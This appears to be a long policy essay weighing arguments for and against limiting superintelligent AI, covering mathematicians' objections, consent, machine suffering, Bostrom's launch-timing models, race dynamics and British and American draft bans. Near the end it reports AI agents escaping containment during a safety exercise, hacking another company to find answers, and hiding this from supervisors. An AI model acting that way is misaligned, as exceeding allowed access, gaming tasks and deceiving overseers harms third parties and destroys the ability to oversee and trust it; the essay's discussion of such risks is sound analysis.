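An older example shows how a problem can be solved without being explained. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, contrasts two discoveries about equations of degree five and higher. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. A machine that delivered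 only Abel's answer would have settled the question but left out the explanation, which was most of what made the question worth asking.

Not everyone in the field accepts the first premise. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Others have the opposite priorities, and he does not think either attitude is wrong. Peter Scholze, who did sign, had expressed the declaration's view in June, when he told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics.

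*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two more objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that his colleagues routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. This shows that no single person has to understand everything, but not that mathematics could do without understanding, because people did work through the parts of that proof. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replies that universities and journals were rewarding output over understanding long before AI arrived. He is right, and mathematicians could change those rewards without any law.

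The fourth premise may also become outdated. According to Klainerman, the 2026 Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. But if Tsimerman is right, a machine could supply Galois's theory along with Abel's answer. People could still gain the understanding by learning both from the machine, and would lose only the discovery.

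To justify a limit on what AI may achieve, the argument would have to show that a machine's solution does harm simply by existing. A story from Gowers's childhood suggests that it need not. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

- Cubes: 0, 1, 8, 27, 64
- Differences: 1, 7, 19, 37
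- Differences of the differences: 6, 12, 18
- Next row: 6, 6

Gowers found that taking repeated differences between successive nth powers always ends in a constant row, and that the constant is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This never led him to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he later understood polynomials much better than he otherwise would have. He tells the story to support the declaration's point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. The exercise was useful even though Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier, although it probably helped that Gowers did not know this.

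A machine's solution takes away an adult's reason to spend ten years on the same problem, because careers and prizes go to whoever solves it first. Klainerman quotes Duminil-Copin as saying that OpenAI's mass release of results in October "annihilated" his field. This loss is the best argument for limiting what AI may achieve, because nobody can make a solved problem open again and a field has a limited number of famous problems. Klainerman replies that mathematics keeps producing new questions. Even if AI took over all theorem proving, he argues, people would still have to decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating. This reply is reassuring only as long as people keep that work for themselves or machines remain bad at it.

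The signatories did not ask for a ban. Their declaration accepts that AI could enhance and accelerate mathematical understanding, and says the outcome will largely depend on the people who control AI. The remedies that mathematicians have suggested since then mostly concern how AI is used. Klainerman wants researchers to direct AI's work and take responsibility for the results, and proposes an academic consortium to protect their unpublished ideas. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Terence Tao, another signatory, fears that companies are using AI mainly to test their models. He and others want students to face tougher oral defences and mathematicians to use AI to look for new patterns. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) introduced a letter that same September from 42 mathematicians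 in the Royal Society about the speed of AI development and the risk to humanity. The letter's argument about extinction is separate from the declaration's argument about understanding, and neither supports the other.

Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the signatories see their field as a test case for other professions. How well their argument applies elsewhere depends on what people want from the work. A patient wants the cure, and would gladly take a drug no doctor understood if trials had shown it worked. A teacher who sets an essay has no use for the essay itself, so a perfect one written by a machine is worthless to the teacher. Mathematics is in between, because engineers can use a theorem that nobody finds illuminating, and so is government, where the stakes are much higher.

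### Handing over the decisions

Many people want to make their laws themselves, and a superintelligence can't do that for them, even if it might write better laws than any parliament. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reports. Much of his post was about losing control, but his objection to a handover applies just as well to a machine that would govern kindly and competently. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

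The philosopher Hans Jonas had already given a deeper reason for limits in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Modern technology can affect people far in the future, and Jonas argued that the present generation has a duty to them even though they cannot yet claim any rights. He held that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. By "genuine" he meant more than survival or comfort, and he thought it more important to protect future people's capacity to take responsibility than their happiness. A world of contented people with nothing left to decide would fail his test.

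In the House of Lords debate on superintelligence recorded in Hansard, the Bishop of Hereford gave a more everyday example of what people would lose. Members were about to discuss assisted dying. He said that love for the suffering led some of them to support a change in the law, that love for the vulnerable led others to oppose it, and that they would argue, compromise and perhaps change their minds. A machine could give them the best answer in a second, if there is one, but it could not give them the experience of having settled the matter together.

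The obvious reply is that choosing to delegate is a form of self-government. Voters delegate to parliaments, which delegate to central banks, and few people think a country with an independent central bank has stopped governing itself. If a nation voted to let a machine run its economy, it would be strange to block that choice in the name of self-government.

This reply works for delegation that people can take back, but not for a permanent handover. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom does not allow people to sell themselves into slavery, because that would use their freedom to abolish it. A permanent handover would also bind people who never agreed to it. Sixty years after a referendum with a voting age of 18, nobody under 78 would have had a vote in it.

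A safe superintelligence would give power back when asked, so this argument alone is not a reason to forbid building one. But the right to take power back would be of little use if people had become dependent on machines in the way Kaczynski described. Legislatures could guard against this by setting an expiry date on every delegation of power and reserving some decisions entirely for humans. These measures would limit a machine's authority but not its intelligence.

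Someone might still want a limit on a safe machine's intelligence because people would be too tempted to defer to it. A politician who overruled an adviser that was nearly always right would usually do harm, and voters would notice. On this view, a country should refuse the machine for the same reason that a gambler asks a casino to bar him. This assumes that people would give in to the temptation, and there is some evidence against that, since governments have ignored excellent advice throughout history.

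### Whether people have agreed

An obedient superintelligence has to obey someone. In the Lords debate Lord Strasburger warned that a small group in control of one could concentrate economic and political power and leave most people politically powerless. Klainerman asks a similar question about the effort to give AI human values: whose values, and who gets to decide? Even a group with the best intentions would face the objection that nobody has the right to remake everyone's world without their consent:

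1. A superintelligence would change nearly everyone's life in ways they could not opt out of.
2. Nobody may deliberately impose such a change without the agreement of the people who would live with it.
3. The companies trying to build a superintelligence do not have that agreement.
4. So they should not build it unless they get it.

Without qualification, the second premise would have forbidden the Industrial Revolution. Nobody voted on the steam engine or the internet, and people who disliked the industrial world had to live in it anyway. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that consent is necessary when a change is foreseeable, enormous and very hard to reverse. Unlike the makers of early steam engines, several AI companies have more or less announced that they mean to surpass human beings at nearly all intellectual work.

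People could also consent to a superintelligence. If consent had to be unanimous, one objector could block a machine that might have cured other people's cancer. If a majority were enough, a 60 percent vote in a world of eight billion people would override 3.2 billion of them. Either way, some people would impose their choice on others. Democracies accept this when an elected legislature decides after open debate. No such body exists for the whole world, so in practice consent would have to come from many national legislatures.

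Polls give a rough idea of public opinion, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, 64 percent thought that developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Because the 64 percent includes both people who want a conditional limit and people who want a permanent one, we cannot tell how many would object to a machine that had been proven safe. The survey also described the alternative as "fast, unregulated" development, which few people would endorse.

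In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87 percent of British respondents supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported outlawing AI that is "smarter than human". At least 27 percent therefore supported the safety law but not the ban. "Smarter than human" could also describe a machine well short of superintelligence. Campaigners commissioned both surveys, neither of which measured what people would think after a long public debate. The surveys are good evidence that developers do not have public consent now, but weak evidence that the public would withhold it from a safe machine.

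The consent argument would therefore still apply even if a machine were proven safe, but the limit it supports would end once people consented. Some proposals to ban superintelligence already make public support a condition for lifting the ban.

### Machines that could suffer

A machine that is safe for people could still suffer. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wanted it revised as people learned more. In his paper *Artificial Suffering*, he argues that evolution has already filled the planet with suffering, and that nobody should risk a second explosion of it before understanding what consciousness and suffering are.

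Metzinger listed four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself as a self, and have some states that feel bad. It must also be unable to recognise those states as representations, so that it experiences the pain as its own and cannot detach itself from it. A developer could prevent suffering by reliably ruling out any one of these conditions, but there is no agreed test for any of them in a machine.

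The number of copies makes the risk unusual. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of being able to suffer, and a company runs a million copies of it. Since the copies are alike, probably none of them can suffer, but there is a 1 percent chance that all million can. A breeder who is wrong about one kind of animal can stop after breeding the first few, but a software company might run a million copies within hours.

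Many people doubt that machines could be conscious. Klainerman compares the idea that consciousness will "emerge" from a complex system to invoking the hand of God, because nobody has specified how it would happen. The Vatican holds that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, since emotions involve the body. But if nobody can explain how consciousness arises, developers can't be sure they won't create it. That uncertainty is a reason for caution when there could be very many victims, though it does not show how much caution is enough.

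Another objection is that Metzinger's reasoning also seems to imply that nobody should have children, since every child will suffer at some point. Few people accept that conclusion. Parents can reply that they know roughly what a human life is like and expect their child's life to be good overall. Developers don't know what a machine's life would be like or whether it would be good overall. If they learned how to build conscious machines that were reliably happy, the case for the moratorium would be much weaker, though they would then have to ask whether it was right to design a happy being to obey them.

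Metzinger's proposed moratorium restricts machine consciousness, which intelligence may not require. It would therefore permit a superintelligence without consciousness. It would rule out superintelligence only if such a system had to be conscious, or if its developers could not tell whether it was.

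## What a ceiling would cost

Critics of an imposed limit on AI argue that people would lose the benefits of superintelligence, that the limit might achieve nothing because someone else would build superintelligence anyway, and that enforcing the limit might require surveillance and concentrated power that are dangerous in themselves. These arguments are stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few years.

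### Lives lost by waiting

The largest benefit at stake is probably medical. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but will eventually die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with good aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

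A simple calculation gives the amount of safety that a delay would have to bring. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion. Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, unless it killed everyone. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8.2 billion:

60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percent

For people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If a year of safety research lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, waiting would save an expected 82 million lives, which is more than would be lost because of the delay.

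The break-even point moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents every death | 0.73 points |
| It prevents only half of them | 0.37 points |
| Years of life count, with 10 gained per person saved and 40 lost per person in an extinction | 0.18 points |
| It also ends other dangers that carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year | 0.83 points |
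| 100 billion future people count as much as those alive now | 0.06 points |

The second row also covers the case in which AI below the limit could prevent half the deaths by itself, since a limit sacrifices only the benefits that permitted systems can't supply. Aguirre thinks there are few such benefits, and says humanity could still deliberately develop a superhuman system later if one of them required it. That would be too late for people who died in the meantime.

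The fourth row comes from the reply to Miotti in Persuasion, which argues that hampering AI could deprive people of tools against pandemics, asteroids and runaway climate change. This is a good argument against stopping AI in general, but a weaker one against limiting superintelligence, because a specialised system might design a vaccine just as well.

New medicines would need trials and factories before they reached patients. If that took ten years, delaying a cure's discovery by a year would still lead to an extra year of deaths, starting ten years later.

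### Counting future generations

In the last row of the table, counting future people makes a delay easier to justify. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) took this reasoning much further. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. On these figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

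Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, even though it looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny part of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, he held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. By that standard, a year's delay needs to reduce the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

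The conclusion depends on treating the absence of happy people as a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it. It also assumes a very long future. If humanity faced a 1 percent risk of extinction in every later century, it could expect to last about 10,000 years. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only about 100 years, which is still longer than most proposed pauses.

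Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. A permanent ban on superintelligence would qualify if people could never settle the galaxies without it. Someone who accepts his argument can support a very long delay but should oppose a permanent ban, unless superintelligence were almost certain to end in disaster.

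### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should give more weight to speed, because the beneficiaries have to survive until the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper adopts that view and sets future generations aside. In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would lower their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

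(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

The comparison is with never launching, so it counts against a permanent ban but not against a delay. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to wait is

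t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which that risk declines, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
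|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety research makes slow progress. If research is very fast, people soon have most of the safety they can get, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting.

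The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, to give people an average of 40 more years, which assumes that death is equally likely at every age. The actual rate is about 0.73 percent, because most people are not yet old. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, using the actual rate in his formula raises the best wait from eight months to more than eleven years. The true answer is somewhat lower, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the risk halves each year, the best wait rises only from 2.6 years to 4.4. Bostrom's finding that delays should usually be short therefore depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

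Adding up expected years of life also has a consequence that few people would accept. Bostrom writes in a note that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years would then count as better than never launching, because it would give an average of 42 years per person.

Later versions of the model allow for impatience, a better quality of life after launch and a reluctance to risk the years people already have. The acceptable risks remain very high. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice in one version is to wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk is 21 percent.

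Bostrom also thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. This would save time if people could hold such a system safely while they studied it, but those who fear losing control doubt that they could.

Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor would gain more from haste because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He grants that anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence could make much longer waits worthwhile. In one scenario with an 80 percent initial risk, such medicine lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. It would weaken his case more than almost anything else, but he does not estimate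 how likely it is.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future people and what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. A comment defending Bostrom's paper describes the interests of existing people as one component of a more complex moral view, perhaps represented alongside others in a "moral parliament". Examining one component at a time is reasonable, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. But he set aside the interests of future people, which he argued in 2003 would justify waiting millions of years.

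### The price of a short delay

A delay of about a year could be a small sacrifice if safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that can reach each level of capability at most 12 months late, or a rival will catch up. The company first devotes its computing power to safety. Its supply of chips quadruples within the year, so it can then carry out its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

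In Gan's main scenario, this plan lowers the chance of an irreversible loss of control from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose all the value of the company's services over two years, but only 13 percent of it over five. That 67-point drop in risk is about 90 times what a year's delay needs to break even. Even if only one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone, the delay would be expected to save about nine times as many lives as it lost.

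The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than 57 percent of what the scenario assumes, no plan can both keep the danger under Gan's monthly cap and meet the deadline. The company would then have to accept more risk or let its rival catch up.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

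Many people who would like a limit think it would be useless. Their argument has four steps:

1. If people can build a superintelligence, someone will.
2. If careful developers hold back, a less careful one will build it first.
3. A less careful developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. So holding back makes a catastrophe more likely.

The Cosmos Institute uses the term "technocalvinism" for the belief that technology is preordained and that its makers are therefore blameless. The term fits developers who use inevitability as an excuse. But a government can't dismiss the argument from inevitability so easily, because a race to build AI may be hard to stop even if everyone in it bears some blame.

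*Are Technologies Inevitable*, which discusses both sides, offers some support for the first premise. The range of possible inventions is huge, and early leads tend to persist for accidental reasons, so history could have produced different technologies. But if only a few inventions are really useful, people may reach them by many different routes. Superintelligence could be one of these, since several kinds of research might lead to it. Even then, when it arrived would depend on what people did, and a later arrival could give safety research time to catch up.

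In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples of technologies that people delayed or gave up. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In England, nobody built mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a mistaken belief that Parliament had banned them. Maas's full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study.

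Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. He is probably right, but in many of his examples states held back because of cost, infighting or doubts that the technology would work. Treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seem to have been decisive in only a few. Giving up a nuclear-powered aircraft that was expensive and dangerous to fly is weak evidence that a state would give up something that promised it lasting supremacy.

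Three cases of restraint on principle are more relevant:

- **Human cloning.** Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later there is no confirmed birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban the practice, and few people have much to gain from it.
- **Heritable genome editing.** Most scientists opposed editing embryos for pregnancy, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison.
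- **Biological weapons.** The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international convention banned them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme.

These cases show that people do not always build what they can, and that a rule can survive a violation. One scientist's experiment did not make edited babies normal, and the Soviet programme did not lead other countries to abandon the convention. But a single violation of a limit on superintelligence might be enough to cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The nuclear record is a weak precedent for the same reason, since nine states have the bomb even though most programmes ended without one.

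AI also lacks several conditions that made restraint easier in the past. According to Maas, states found it easier to abandon technologies that took many years of work to earn money, or that a single institution controlled. AI companies make money from every intermediate step, and several of them are competing. Maas wrote in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* that restraint for AI deserved study, but that he did not yet think it was warranted.

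### Rivals who fear the same disaster

The second premise assumes that a rival will go ahead when others stop. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as well as its enemies, so a rival might have its own reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

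A simplified calculation gives the idea. Let a safe victory be worth 1 and a catastrophe cost C, and suppose that a state which races alone is certain to finish first. Racing is then worth

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

This is negative when C exceeds about 5.7. If the state assigns pausing a value of zero, it should pause whenever it considers the catastrophe at least six times as bad as victory is good.

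The full model also includes the size of the leader's advantage and what the loser can expect, and it has four possible results. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, which is most likely when they are almost level. In between, either each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader pauses but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The futility argument fits only the results in which both states race or the state behind races alone.

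The model's outcome depends on how leaders perceive the danger. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a pause, but argue from opinion polls and expert warnings that this room is growing. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Public alarm also doesn't necessarily change a government's calculations. Still, the model is a good answer to the claim that self-interest always favours racing.

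A country that pauses alone has much less time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader can stop for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, whether the full-speed transition to the most advanced AI takes 18 months or 36. This result partly reflects the model's assumption that the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up. But if it is roughly right, a leader could spend a year on safety work without falling behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself and needs no new authority to enforce it. The futility argument is a weak objection to such a pause, though it is a strong one to a permanent ban by a single country.

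### The danger of enforcement

A lasting worldwide ban would need someone to enforce it. Bostrom explored how far this could go in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. If any small group could use it, governments would need extremely effective domestic policing to stop nearly every attempt. If states had strong reasons to use it, some global authority would have to restrain them.

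To illustrate the first requirement, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI monitored the recordings and alerted officers to suspicious behaviour. The system would have cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He did not recommend it. A despotic government could use it to make rebellion impossible, and a world government controlled by the wrong people might never let anyone try an alternative. He argued only that the danger of a black ball is one reason to create such powers, to be weighed against the reasons not to.

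How much surveillance a ban on superintelligence would need depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. As long as it takes enormous data centres, inspectors have only a few sites to watch, and ordinary citizens need not notice. But better methods reduce the computing power required. If the requirement halved every year, a project that needs a million chips today would need about a thousand in ten years and about one chip in twenty years. Governments would then have to monitor anyone with a suitable computer, unless they had already stopped the research that improves the methods.

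Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban that covers research into better AI algorithms. Such a ban would limit the number of places to inspect, but governments would have to police ideas. If governments allowed the research to continue, a pause could make matters worse when it ended, because developers could immediately use chips and methods that had improved for years.

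Enforcement could also move the danger without reducing it. Bostrom lists several ways a pause might backfire. Work could move to less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could put AI under military control, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

These dangers are real, but similar ones would exist without a limit. A government or company with an obedient superintelligence could watch and control people far more thoroughly than any inspectorate. AI well below that level already makes surveillance cheaper, and a ban would not change that. Someone who fears tyranny therefore has to compare the powers needed to enforce a limit with the powers a superintelligence would give its owner. The limit looks much less dangerous if it is a short pause that covers a few data centres, but the comparison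 is far less clear for a permanent ban that reaches into every home.

A temporary limit might also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. Leaders might usually be healthy enough to wait a few more decades, and when they grew old, healthier successors could also choose to wait. He thinks competition would normally prevent such repeated delay. It would be most likely under a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing, and a ban strict enough to last would probably need one or the other.

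## How a limit could be defined and enforced

A law against superintelligence has to describe something nobody has built, precisely enough that developers know what is forbidden and inspectors can recognise a breach. Campaigners, legislators and researchers have proposed five kinds of limit: on what an AI system can do, on how much computation goes into training it, on how soon one generation may help build the next, on whether AI may do AI research, and on what AI systems are allowed to do in the world.

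Four imaginary systems help to compare the proposals:

- a theorem prover that beats every mathematician at finding proofs but can do nothing else
- a protein designer that beats every laboratory at its one task and could design a toxin as easily as a medicine
- a million agents, each about as capable as a good human professional, that work together in one company's data centres
- a general superintelligence that every expert accepts is obedient and harmless

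People who fear losing control will want a rule that covers the million agents but not the theorem prover. Whether a limit still applies to the safe superintelligence shows whether it is conditional, because a limit based only on danger should no longer apply once a system is safe.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and when the project has "strong public buy-in". Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes both conditions in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

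The theorem prover and the protein designer are too narrow to count as superintelligence, so this ban would not affect them. The safe superintelligence would meet the first condition but not necessarily the second, since the public could still refuse it. The Statement combines the arguments from danger and consent, and people can support it without agreeing on which matters more. Its weak point is the million agents, because none of them exceeds the best humans, even if together they would be as hard to stop as a superintelligence.

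The Statement is a public appeal with no legal force, so it can leave its tests vague, but a statute would have to define them. If 900 of 1,000 specialists thought a design was safe and 100 thought it would kill everyone, some people would call that a consensus and others would not. Legislators would also have to decide whose buy-in counts, because a vote in the country that builds the machine would leave out most of the people it affects. They could fill these gaps, for example by asking several national academies to judge safety and having parliament vote on whether to consent.

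### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote a bill for Britain, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, for sympathetic lawmakers to introduce, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Both Britain and the United States had bills by 8 September 2026, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by a system's power to cause harm and does not mention intelligence. It covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A program that could only disable every police and army network would therefore count as a superintelligence, while the theorem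 prover would not, no matter how good its proofs were.

The safe superintelligence would almost certainly be illegal, because the ban depends on what a system can do rather than how it is expected to behave. A thief or a bad government could take control of an obedient machine and give it different orders, which weakens any argument its developers might make that a machine proven harmless cannot cause damage. The draft also rules out the defences that the work was meant to bring benefits and that the company was following a voluntary safety code. No clause ends the ban once someone proves that a design is safe, so it would stay in force until Parliament repealed it, even though the campaign's reasons for it, which are about danger, would no longer apply.

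The million agents are a harder case. They might well be able to overwhelm the police, but the draft does not specify whether many cooperating programs count as one AI system, so a court could decide either way. One extra sentence in the definition would settle it.

A definition based only on power would also take effect too late, because nobody can do more than guess whether a machine could defeat an army before it happens. The draft therefore regulates "precursors" too, which include computing power and four skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An AI system is treated as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human control over the main steps. Anyone who sets out to improve one of these skills materially counts as helping to develop a superintelligence. The maximum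 penalty is life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The protein designer could fall under these rules. If the system can produce a finished toxin from a one-line request, the person who typed the request has contributed very little, so the system arguably has the fourth skill. A developer who only wanted better medicines would not have improved that skill on purpose, but might still be guilty of recklessness. Under the draft, a court presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work has improved a precursor skill, but must still decide whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

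### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing it three weeks later. Their first definition, in the short summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives a definition much like the later one for the bills before Congress,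 S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The change is bigger than it looks, because an office assistant that did thirty kinds of work as well as an average adult might have met the first definition but would not meet the second.

Under the later wording, the theorem prover is legal because it surpasses people in only one domain. The safe superintelligence is permanently illegal because of its performance, even if it could not harm anyone. The million agents only match humans, so the ban would apply to them only if together they could disempower humanity and a court treated them as a single system.

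The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, adds evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. An AI that designs proteins well enough to invent medicines would probably help someone design a biological weapon too. Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI, so he presumably doesn't want to lose such tools. According to the sponsors' release, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could allow these tools to stay in use. But the law can't settle whether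 it is technically possible to remove such an AI's ability to design toxins and leave its other abilities intact.

A separate part of the bill would pause the development of "advanced" AI, generally meaning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This would give the executive branch considerable power over how long the pause lasted. A president could prolong it by leaving posts vacant or shorten it by rushing through weak rules.

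### Whether current models already qualify

Aguirre cites estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the American pause's compute threshold would cover it and any model trained with more compute. People could keep using released models, but companies could not modify or fine-tune them, even to correct a fault, according to The Standard.

Some models also seem to have the precursor traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This behaviour fits two items on the American list (unauthorised cyberattacks and deceiving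 humans) and at least one British precursor skill. The British draft would make it a crime to set out to make a model materially better at such a skill, but would not ban a model merely for having it.

It is less clear whether any model counts as a superintelligence. Under the American definition, the answer depends largely on which humans the model has to exceed. Aguirre thought in 2024 that leading systems were already about as good as ordinary people at many kinds of task, and they have improved greatly since. A prosecutor who compared today's best models with an average adult would have a reasonable case. Compared with the best specialist in each domain, the models fall short, as METR's findings on AI research at Anthropic indicate. The British definition is harder to meet, since there is no good evidence that any current model could overpower the British state.

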